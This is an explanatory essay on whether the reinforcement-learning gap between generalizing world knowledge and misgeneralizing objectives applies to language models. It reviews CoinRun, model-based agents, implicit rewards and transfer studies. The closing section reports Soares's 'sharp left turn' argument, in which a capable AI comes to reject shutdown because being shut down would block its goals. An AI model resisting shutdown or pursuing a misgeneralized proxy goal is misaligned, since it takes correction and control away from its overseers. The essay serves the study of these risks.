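# Whether the gap between dynamics and objective generalization in reinforcement learning carries over to language models

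## Model-based agents, language models and the gap in question

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring its actions with a numerical reward and adjusting the agent so that it earns more reward. When their surroundings change, some trained agents remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal, and researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents that had learned to fetch a coin kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin.

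*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent stops acting competently. One of its examples shows both. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

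Many people read such results as a sign of a general gap, in which what a system learns about how its world works stays accurate under out-of-distribution conditions where its learned objective fails. Conditions are out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data in some respect that matters. An objective here is whatever a system's behaviour actually pursues, which may differ from what its designers trained it to pursue.

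Whether the gap extends to language models matters in practice because developers first teach these models a great deal about the world and then, in a much shorter stage, train them to behave well. If the gap carries over, a model in an unfamiliar situation would stay competent but stop behaving well. The gap is easiest to state for an agent that stores its knowledge and its goal in separate components, but a language model stores both in one set of weights.

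### How a model-based agent chooses what to do

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is the situation of the environment at one moment, and an action is what the agent does next. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Model-free agents learn a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose its actions.

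A model-based agent has a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model, which scores states. Many such agents also have a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, so they can plan without predicting every step to the end of the episode.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how PlaNet, an agent from 2018, uses these parts together to plan. PlaNet first estimates the current state from its observations. It then generates many possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps, simulates each one with the dynamics model, and adds up the rewards that the reward model assigns. It uses the better sequences to guide the next round of proposals. Agents of this kind typically carry out only the first action of the best sequence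 and then plan again from the new observation.

### A small gridworld

In a three-by-three grid, the agent starts in the bottom-left cell and can move up, down, left or right. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the apple adds 10. An episode ends when the agent reaches the apple or the red tile, or after six moves.

In every training layout, the apple was on a red tile, so the rules "apples give a reward of 10" and "red tiles give a reward of 10" fit the reward data equally well. If the reward model learned the second rule, red is a proxy, meaning a feature that occurred together with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.

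In the test layout, the apple is in the top-left corner, two moves straight up from the start. The red tile is in the bottom-right corner. A wall fills the cell between the start and the red tile, so the shortest path to the tile is up, right, right, down. The red tile also has a trap with a penalty of 10. No training layout had a trap, and the reward model does not account for the penalty.

If the agent has a correct dynamics model, it predicts that moving into the wall will leave it where it is. The planner scores going up twice at −2, because the moves subtract 2 and the reward model gives the apple no value. It scores the detour to the red tile at 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent chooses the detour. It follows that route without error and earns −4 − 10 = −14. With the same dynamics model and the right reward model, it would have gone up twice and earned 8.

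A worse dynamics model that ignores walls predicts that two moves to the right will reach the red tile, for a score of 8. With this model, the agent tries to go right, hits the wall, plans again from the same cell, and repeats this until its six moves run out, for a score of −6.

| Dynamics model | Apple on the red tile, no trap | Apple elsewhere, trap on the red tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores walls | −6 | −6 |
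| Correct | 6 | −14 |

The reward model is the same throughout the table. A better dynamics model helps a great deal where the proxy and the goal coincide, but does harm where they differ. Ngo and colleagues make this point about model-based policies in general. They write that improving the transition model (their term for the dynamics model) would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but could increase goal misgeneralization if the reward model has a systematic bias, because the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

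This result depends on the trap. Without it, the accurate agent would end on −4, slightly better than the −6 of the agent stuck at the wall. How much harm an agent does by competently pursuing a wrong goal depends on what it reaches by following the proxy.

The value function mixes what the agent has learned about dynamics with what it has learned about the objective. With the correct dynamics model and the red-tile reward, the start cell is worth 6, and the next three cells on the route are worth 7, 8 and 9. With the dynamics model that ignores walls, the start cell is worth 8, even though the goal is the same. Single actions can also mislead. From the start, the agent that seeks apples and the agent that seeks red tiles both move up first, so an observer who saw only that move could not tell them apart.

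### How a language model comes to be

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers train it in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually open account of this process for a family of six models. The figures below are for the largest, which has 375 billion parameters.

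In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicted the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team says this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge. Midtraining continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, instruction following and records of software agents at work. "Midtraining" has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, usually one that is shorter than pretraining and uses more specialized data.

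The team then used post-training to shape the model's behaviour. They ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, such as search and tool use. In each, the model attempted tasks, an automatic verifier scored the outcomes, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The team merged the five resulting sets of weights into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. This last step used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the number used in earlier training.

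The verifier was separate from the model. In the older method, training from human feedback, a reward model scores the answers. This is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and it is also separate from the model that users get. Post-training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and French. The training stages also overlap in content. *K2-Horizon* lists instruction-following data in the pretraining corpus, so a model may have learned some habits of an assistant well before being rewarded for them.

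Zhu gives a reason why an agent need not have separate networks for its dynamics model and its policy. If the agent's history is written as one long text of alternating observations and actions, a single next-token objective trains the model to predict both the next observation, as a dynamics model does, and the next action, as a policy does. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences may still predict poorly what follows from an unfamiliar action or what happens many steps ahead.

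However, a value-like signal does have a location inside the network. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small subset of neurons predicts the value of a state, and that these neurons carry over across datasets and models. A value estimate is still not an objective because, as in the gridworld, it depends on what the system expects to happen as well as on what it is trying to achieve.

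Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, meaning models before post-training, with their post-trained versions. He used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a property can be read from a network's internal states. For the truth of negated statements, probes scored at or near the maximum in every model, yet several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made the answers worse at telling the two apart, although probes still separated them well. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how information reached the answer. This gives some support for treating knowledge and behaviour as different things even inside one network. It does not support picturing behaviour as a detachable last layer, because in the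 two models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage, the weights behind the change in the authorship judgments were in the early layers.

### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

There is one place where something like a separate reward model appears in the mathematics. In the classic recipe, developers maximize reward but charge the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one they had before reinforcement learning began. For a prompt x and an answer y, with π(y | x) the probability that the model gives y, they maximize

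average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows why this is the optimum by rewriting the objective for a given prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so no policy can do better than π_opt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt, because training shifts the reference model towards high-reward answers rather than maximizing reward without restraint.

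Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The reward is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which post-training changed the answer's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They used this identity to build a training method that needs no separate reward model, and concluded that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward".

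Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and the reference model complies with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2. Let the reward be 0 for complying and 2 for refusing, with β = 1. The formula gives compliance a weight of 0.8 and refusal a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so after rescaling, the new model refuses about 65 percent of the time. The log-ratio is ln(0.65 / 0.2) ≈ 1.18 for refusing and ln(0.35 / 0.8) ≈ −0.82 for complying. These differ by 2, which equals the difference in reward. Halving β weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model and raises refusals to 93 percent.

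One could take the reward model out of a model-based agent and combine it with another agent's dynamics model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, did something similar with language models. They took the log-probabilities of a large base model and added the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base. For example, they added the difference in log-probabilities between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat and base models to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base model. In their illustration, a question asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model responds with a place of birth but names the wrong city, while the large base model gives the right city more probability but does not reliably stick to the question. The combination answers the question with the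 right city.

In tests judged by GPT-4 across three model families, enlarging the pretrained part mostly improved factual accuracy, while enlarging the fine-tuned part mostly made responses more helpful. Adding the log-ratio of a small model's fine-tuned to pretrained probabilities to a large base model's log-probabilities recovered nearly 70 percent of the factual gain of a fully fine-tuned large model. This is the closest language models come to having separate components, and the split is roughly between world knowledge and behaviour.

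The analogy is imperfect in several ways, however. The most basic problem is that an implicit reward always exists. Any fine-tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio, so finding such a reward is no evidence that anything in the network represents a goal. The log-ratio also reflects knowledge as well as goals. For example, training a model further on chemistry textbooks makes correct chemistry answers more likely, which raises their implicit reward.

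Knowledge also enters the log-ratio in another way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out the formula one token at a time and finds that the log-ratio for a token equals the reward plus the change in value from the old state to the new one. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to models that use tools and talk with users, where the next observation is partly random. There the log-ratio no longer recovers the reward itself but gives the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the model's expected result from that point. An action can score well because it is rewarded or because the model expects it to lead to reward later, as moving up did in the gridworld.

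The formula also idealizes current practice. *K2-Horizon* used no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues argue that methods that instead clip the size of each change impose an approximate penalty, but their proof assumes that every probability stays within a narrow band around its reference value, which is a strong assumption over a long training run.

Finally, an implicit reward can generalize differently from a reward computed another way from the same kind of network. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from six language models on identical data. One of each pair scored answers by the log-ratio, the other by a linear layer on the network's internal representation. The log-ratio version did worse on paraphrased and translated answers because it relied more on the specific words,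 but it did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were outside its training data. How far a learned reward generalizes therefore depends on how it is computed and on how the new data differ, even with the same starting model and training data. A model can also rank answers well without being able to produce good ones. In another experiment, a small model's log-ratio picked out correct solutions to a graph puzzle with 99 percent accuracy on unseen graphs, although the model could not produce a single correct solution itself.

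### Matching the parts

| Model-based agent | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The text only describes the situation, often incompletely |
| Action | The next token, a whole answer or a tool call | The choice of unit changes what the log-ratio measures |
| Dynamics model | World knowledge, mostly from pretraining | Much of it is not about what follows from an action |
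| Reward model | The log-ratio of post-trained to reference model | It always exists, and it absorbs knowledge and expected consequences |
| Value function | Internal signals that predict success | They mix goal and prediction |
| Planning | No built-in search; a model can write out a plan | Ordinary answers involve no explicit comparison of futures |
| Objective | Dispositions | There are many, and they need not add up to one goal |

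For the dynamics row, the claim worth testing concerns world knowledge, meaning what a system has learned about how things are and what follows from what. In the token-by-token setting of Rafailov and colleagues, the state is the text, the action is a token, and the dynamics append the token to the text. Every model gets this right, so if that were the dynamics model, the gap would exist trivially and be of no interest.

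A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers test refusal most because it is easy to count, but a model that stops refusing may still be truthful, stay on task and write clean code. Losing one disposition is therefore weaker evidence that the objective has changed than the gridworld agent's walk to the red tile, because a single reward model governed everything that agent did. Dispositions may also be linked through a persona, the character a language model writes as, so a shift in persona could change many of them at once.

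Facts about human values belong on the knowledge side. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. Developers want a model to know about it but not to assert it half the time. Ngo and colleagues apply the same distinction to goals. A highly capable model may understand what its developers wanted and still not adopt it, since training selects for low loss and for whatever the learning process is biased towards, and understanding alone does not change what training has selected. Suppose the gridworld's state includes a gauge of how pleased the designers are, and the dynamics model correctly predicts that the gauge will plunge when the agent steps on the red tile. The planner will still send the agent there, because the reward model gives the gauge no weight. For the same reason, an ethics exam mainly tests what a language model knows.

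### Generalization and retention

The gap in agents concerns generalization, which is performance on inputs unlike those in training, with the weights unchanged. The gridworld agent, for example, was tested on a new layout without retraining. Much of the evidence on language models instead concerns retention, which is whether something learned survives further training. Experiments that remove a model's refusals with a little extra training measure retention, as do experiments with benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary, harmless data.

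Generalization and retention can each fail without the other. A disposition might hold on every strange prompt anyone can devise and still vanish after a few hundred new training examples. A model might also retain a fact through years of further training, yet fail to recall it when a question is phrased unusually. Generalization depends on which of the many rules that fit the training data the network happened to learn, such as "apples" or "red tiles", while retention depends on how far new training overwrites the weights that produced the old behaviour.

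Developers can retrain a model-based agent's dynamics model on grids with walls and leave its reward model untouched. Language models usually do not allow this, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights that serve both knowledge and dispositions, so teaching the model one thing can disturb another. This makes retention urgent to study in language models, but a finding that dispositions are easier to overwrite than facts would not by itself show that dispositions generalize less far.

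The standard definition of goal misgeneralization tests capabilities and goals differently. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in a new setting if a small amount of tuning, or a better prompt, quickly gets it to perform the task well there. They judge its goal by what it does in that setting with no tuning. They call the definition of capability provisional, and it is reasonable for identifying systems that could have done the right thing but did something else. It is uneven as a way to compare how far knowledge and objectives generalize, because testing knowledge after some tuning but dispositions at the first attempt can produce an apparent gap even where the two generalize equally well.

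## How well the gap is established in reinforcement learning agents

When people speak of the gap, they usually have the CoinRun result in mind. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to give the first experimental demonstration of the failure. They suggested that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". On that reading, CoinRun shows learned dynamics generalizing where a learned reward does not, but the CoinRun agents had no dynamics model.

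### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game with levels generated by a program. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives the game's only reward, worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

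Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it at test time, and doing so in more levels helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed it less often than a policy that could not see it, so they had not learned to ignore it entirely.

These agents were model-free. Each had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, a value function that guides the actor's training. Neither predicts the next state. Such an agent can get through a level with habits like jumping when there is a gap ahead, without representing what would happen if it acted differently. CoinRun therefore shows that competence can persist when pursuit of the intended goal does not, which is a weaker result than showing that a dynamics model stays accurate after a reward model fails.

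There is some evidence about what one component, the critic, learned. Langosco and colleagues computed the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same rewards, and no single part of the agent held its objective.

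Another problem is that the test challenged the agents' goal much more than their skills. Moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end of the level, but jumping, falling and enemies worked as before, and the new levels came from the same generator. To test whether knowledge of dynamics generalizes further than an objective, researchers need a shift that challenges both. A shift can make skills fail too, as happened when Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down.

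Agents' preferences can extend to new conditions in an orderly way, though not always as a designer would have wanted, so it is also a little misleading to say that the objective "fails". In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 model-free agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them first with one target object and then with another. They then tested which object each agent chose in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, and in about 90 percent of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, which is evidence about retention and suggests that learned objectives are not especially fragile.

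It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it mostly followed colour. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape.

Goal misgeneralization also depends on the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximizing average reward across levels with minimizing worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result. If one level in a thousand distinguishes the proxy from the goal, and an agent that follows the proxy loses 10 points there, its average reward falls by only 0.01 points. Training for average reward therefore barely discourages following the proxy, but the agent's worst-case regret is the full 10 points. The paper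 proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its gridworld experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policies that the theory calls for.

### Carrying a dynamics model over to a new task

The evidence on separate components comes mostly from transfer experiments, in which researchers keep some parts of a trained agent, reset others, and train the agent on something new. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, did this with a version of MuZero, a model-based agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures. They first let it explore Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, for 150 million steps. It received no reward for achievements in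 this phase, only an internal bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They then trained it on the game's real rewards for one million steps, after which it earned an average reward of 12.7, versus 8.5 for an agent trained from scratch.

Performance fell when Walker and colleagues reset the dynamics model before this second phase, and fell further when they also reset the policy prior, the network's first guess about which actions are worth searching. Resetting the outputs that estimate reward and value for the current state made no visible difference.

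This result has a simpler explanation than a gap inside a single agent. The reward and value outputs had learned the exploration bonus, so there was no reason to expect them to help with Crafter's achievements, however well they generalize. The policy prior, the part of the agent that most resembles a disposition, also transferred well. The agents trained further on the new task, so the experiment measures how useful each part is as a starting point, not how accurate it is with its weights unchanged. Walker and colleagues chose this design because they expected that resetting parts without retraining would ruin performance.

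Walker and colleagues also tested transfer to a changed environment in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm stayed the same, but the agent had to handle objects that were absent from pretraining. The pretrained agent had only a small advantage over one trained from scratch, and the advantage disappeared after about 20 million of some 85 million frames. The researchers suspect that knowing how the arm moves was not enough. Their evidence that dynamics transfer is therefore weakest where the dynamics are new, which is the case the gap concerns.

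Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, had earlier built an agent with a dynamics module and a separate actor and critic, which they called the "reward module". They trained it to make simulated bodies move forward and then changed the task. When they reversed the reward for a four-legged "ant", so that lower scores were better, they retrained only the reward module. The agent scored −908, against −11.8 for a standard model-free agent fine-tuned on the same amount of data. When they instead made the body denser and damped its joints more, they retrained the parts of the dynamics module that predict movement. Higher scores were again better in this test, and their agent scored 793, against 50 for the model-free agent.

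Separate modules therefore helped whichever part of the problem changed, but the researchers retrained the affected module each time. One of their maze experiments comes closer to testing generalization. They froze a dynamics model that had learned in a maze where every action worked as intended, then used it for planning in mazes that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. The frozen model still helped the agent learn faster. But they trained a new reward module for each of these tasks, so the experiment does not show how well an old one would have worked.

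Roboticists now reuse learned dynamics on a much larger scale. In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on more than two million robot recordings to predict video from actions, then fine-tuned it into both a simulator and a policy. This reuse also involved further training, and the paper does not compare it with how well a reward model transfers.

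The best evidence for the gap comes from Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained agents on recorded movements through a few maze layouts and tested them on held-out layouts without retraining. One method learned a dynamics model and planned with it. The other five learned policies, most with the help of value functions or similar estimates. The planner did best on the new layouts, which is good evidence that learned dynamics can generalize further than learned values and policies.

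However, no agent in this study had to learn what its goal was. The researchers supplied the goal state, and the planner chose actions by scoring how close their predicted results came to it. To make the planner avoid a state, they only had to flip the sign of this score. The planner's advantage also depended on the data. In a simpler two-room environment, when no recorded movement passed through the door between the rooms, the planner reached the other room in only 34 percent of episodes. Another method, which learns a representation of how many steps apart states are, succeeded every time.

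*Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds some indirect support from agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The agents consistently performed worse with an early, less accurate version of the dynamics model than with the fully trained one. The paper presents this as evidence that a well-trained model is reliable enough for moderately unfamiliar actions.

### A theorem on models and value functions

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) also gives a mathematical reason why learning a model first could help. It considers a learner whose world belongs to a known family of deterministic worlds, all with the same reward function. The learner has to work out the optimal value of each action in each state from a set D of observed transitions.

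It can proceed in two ways. It can discard every world that contradicts an observed transition and keep the optimal value functions of the worlds that remain. Call this set H_M(D). Or it can work with value functions directly and keep every one in the family that satisfies the Bellman equation on the observed transitions, which requires the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the best value available from the next state. Call this set H_B(D). The theorem is

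H_M(D) ⊆ H_B(D)

In words, learning a model first never leaves more candidate value functions than learning values directly, and it sometimes leaves fewer.

For example, suppose a game has two possible versions. In version A, a door leads to a blue room and a lever elsewhere works. In version B, the door leads to a green room and the lever is broken. The two rooms are worth the same. The agent goes through the door and enters the blue room. If it is learning a model, it can rule out version B and infer that the lever works. If it is learning values directly, it checks only whether the value of opening the door matches the value of the room behind it. These values match in both versions, so the agent learns nothing about the lever.

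The advantage depends on the family having some structure. If every combination of next states is possible, finding the blue room gives no information about the lever, and the two sets are equal.

Young and colleagues found a similar effect with neural networks in a three-by-three maze. The training data covered every layout with one wall, but only the moves along the path to the goal in the two-wall layouts used for testing. A value function trained directly on these data usually led to a wrong move in at least one cell, while one trained on a learned model's predictions led to correct moves because the model had learned how walls work in general. Both approaches failed without any data from the two-wall layouts. The models were only used to predict forward from states in the data, and Young and colleagues note that planning at the moment of decision could have helped.

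The theorem is not direct evidence for the gap, because it compares a dynamics model with a value function, which also depends on dynamics. It also assumes a fixed reward function, so it cannot explain why a learned reward model would generalize worse than a learned dynamics model.

### Dynamics models can learn proxies too

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that dynamics models can fail much as the objective does in CoinRun. One example uses Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position. In recordings of experts, an agent that is far from the block almost always moves towards it, so a dynamics model can fit these recordings well by predicting movement towards the block, whatever action it receives as input. The researchers then tested a model trained on Push-T on Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block. The model did badly, even though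 Avoid-T needs only ordinary movement in two dimensions.

Every position and every action in Avoid-T also occurred in Push-T, and only some combinations of them were rare there. As in CoinRun, two regularities coincided in training but not in the test, though here the system that relied on the wrong one was a dynamics model.

To check this explanation, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, changed the action, and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. The objective of whoever produced the training data can thus affect what a model learns about dynamics, even when the model has no reward signal.

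The full benchmark has eight such tests, built from four environments. Nam and colleagues ran it on five models that work from images and three that receive the true state directly, and so can't fail by misreading an unfamiliar image. With the true state, planning held up or improved when the agent only had to move through free space. It got worse in every task that involved contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew ten- to a thousandfold. The models that worked from images degraded more. Whether learned dynamics generalize therefore depends a great deal on the kind of dynamics.

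### Why MuZero is an intermediate case

MuZero's dynamics model is also less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 agents on the games Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They had each agent's model predict the total reward from a sequence of actions and compared the prediction with the actual total. Predictions a few steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

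In a second experiment, He and colleagues removed the influence of the policy prior, so that the search no longer favoured the agent's usual actions. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the game's true rules. MuZero's competence therefore depends partly on its tendency to favour familiar actions, which normally keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

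This is contrary evidence, but MuZero's model is not a pure dynamics model. MuZero is trained to predict only rewards, values and the actions that its search recommends, not the next observation, so its internal state needs to keep only what helps with those predictions. In the earlier gridworld, where the apple was always on the red tile in training, such a model could do perfectly well without tracking the apple. If the apple and the tile were then in different places, the agent would lack both the right goal and the knowledge of where the apple was. Knowledge and objective are therefore mixed in MuZero, even though it has a part called a dynamics model. The errors that He and colleagues measured could likewise come from predicting the wrong state, assigning it the wrong reward, or both.

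He and colleagues caution that their results do not automatically apply to agents with additional training losses. There is evidence that such losses help. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added losses to MuZero for tasks such as predicting future images or its own future internal states. They tested it on Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun. After 30 million frames of training, ordinary MuZero did better on new levels than the best earlier methods did after 200 million, and the added losses improved it further. They helped less on new robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. New Procgen levels are a milder shift than those in *AnyGoal*, because they come from the same generator as the training levels and keep much the same rewards.

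### Dynamics, reward and value under the same shift

The direct way to test the gap is to change one agent's environment and compare the errors of its dynamics model, reward model and value function. No published study appears to have done this.

Some studies come close to testing for the gap. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) reports that inaccurate rewards harmed a robot's planning less than dynamics errors that built up over many steps, the opposite of what one would expect from the gap. But those reward errors arose because the reward model had to score inaccurate predicted states, not because the task had changed. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports dynamics errors and reward accuracy separately, but uses them to compare versions of an agent that attend to different numbers of objects.

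A reward model can also be poor in the environment it was trained on. Dynamics usually get a denser training signal than rewards, because every step supplies a next state to predict. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which introduced PlaNet, lists this richer signal among the benefits of planning with a learned model. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found that the reward model of DreamerV3, a leading model-based agent, missed most of the rare rewards in Crafter, the game it was learning.

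Lee and colleagues blame the reward model's missed rewards on the way training penalizes errors. Suppose the only reward in an episode is 1 point at step 4. A model that predicts it at step 5 has a squared error of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. A model that never predicts any reward has a total error of only 1, so training favours predicting nothing over predicting a reward slightly late. When they spread each reward over neighbouring steps, the reward model's predictions improved for 15 of 19 achievements. An observer who tested DreamerV3 only in a new environment could easily mistake this problem for a failure to generalize.

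| Study | What changed at test time | Evidence on dynamics | Evidence on learned reward | Evidence on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Position of the coin | None, as the agents were model-free | None, as there was no reward model | Critic's estimates with and without the coin |
| Walker and colleagues | The reward and, in Meta-World, the objects | Usefulness after retraining | Usefulness after retraining | Usefulness after retraining |
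| Sobal and colleagues | Maze layout | Success of planning | None, as researchers supplied the goal | Success of methods that learn values |
| He and colleagues | Action sequences | Errors mixed with reward errors | Errors mixed with dynamics errors | None |
| Nam and colleagues | Combinations of states and actions | Prediction errors and success of planning | None, as researchers supplied the goal | None |
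| Lee and colleagues | Nothing | None | Predicted against actual rewards | None |

Errors in the dynamics model and the reward model would be hard to compare fairly. In a planner, the reward model scores states that the dynamics model predicts, so a dynamics error can look like a reward error. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) includes a bound on the error in value caused by an imperfect dynamics model, but the bound holds only if the reward function is known. The two errors also have different units, since dynamics errors concern states and reward errors concern points.

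One solution would be to replace the learned components with perfect ones, one at a time, and measure how much performance recovers. In the gridworld with the trap, for example, only a correct reward model would improve performance. Researchers would have to run this test before and after the shift, with the weights frozen, and include shifts that disrupt the agent's model of the dynamics as well as its objective. He and colleagues compared MuZero's learned model with the true game, but they replaced the learned dynamics and rewards together.

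The gap is therefore less well established than its use in arguments suggests. Model-free agents sometimes stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, and a learned dynamics model can be useful in new layouts and for new tasks. But nobody has shown that learned dynamics generally stay accurate under conditions in which learned rewards fail. Together, the results from CoinRun and *AnyGoal* better fit the simpler explanation that a learned component, whether it predicts states or guides the choice of goals, fails when a shift breaks a regularity it relied on.

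Some arguments do not depend on the stronger claim that dynamics models generalize better than reward models. For example, when Ngo and colleagues warn about better dynamics models, they assume that the reward model is biased, so their warning would hold even if the two generalized equally well on average. They offer the model-based agent as a source of intuitions, then turn to a broader notion of goals that also covers model-free agents. An argument that language models will keep their knowledge in unfamiliar situations but lose their good behaviour does depend on a difference in generalization, and the experiments on agents do not yet establish one.

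## The view that the gap carries over

People who expect language models to show the gap mostly argue from how a learning system's errors get corrected, rather than from CoinRun or from agents with separate dynamics and reward models. They say that mistaken beliefs and poor plans cause failures that correct the system in almost every situation, whereas mistaken goals are corrected only where somebody has arranged for it.

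### Soares's claim

The best-known version of this view comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the risks of advanced AI. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), he wrote that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment means that a system pursues what its developers want. He expects that AI systems will at some point become good at subjects far from their training, much as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineers. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the systems to stop behaving well when it happens.

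Soares explains this by comparing good capabilities to an attractor, a state that learning reaches from many starting points. In his view, different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as many facts about sharing out apples rest on arithmetic. That structure doesn't determine what the system uses its abilities for. Soares calls this a free parameter, and he sees no similarly strong pull towards the developers' goals.

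Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains a system in video games and simulations. The system learns to let certain characters shut it down and to give correct answers to moral questions. The company also trains it out of a reasoning error, the habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. Soares expects that after the sharp left turn, the system will still avoid the reasoning error but will no longer accept shutdown, although it learned both behaviors in training.

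Soares claims more than that the gap carries over. He thinks greater competence breaks trained restraints, because a system that plans well will see that being shut down would stop it from reaching almost any goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents' skill at jumping did not change their goal. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of his post, says many readers miss this mechanism and think he is simply observing whether skills or goals generalize more.

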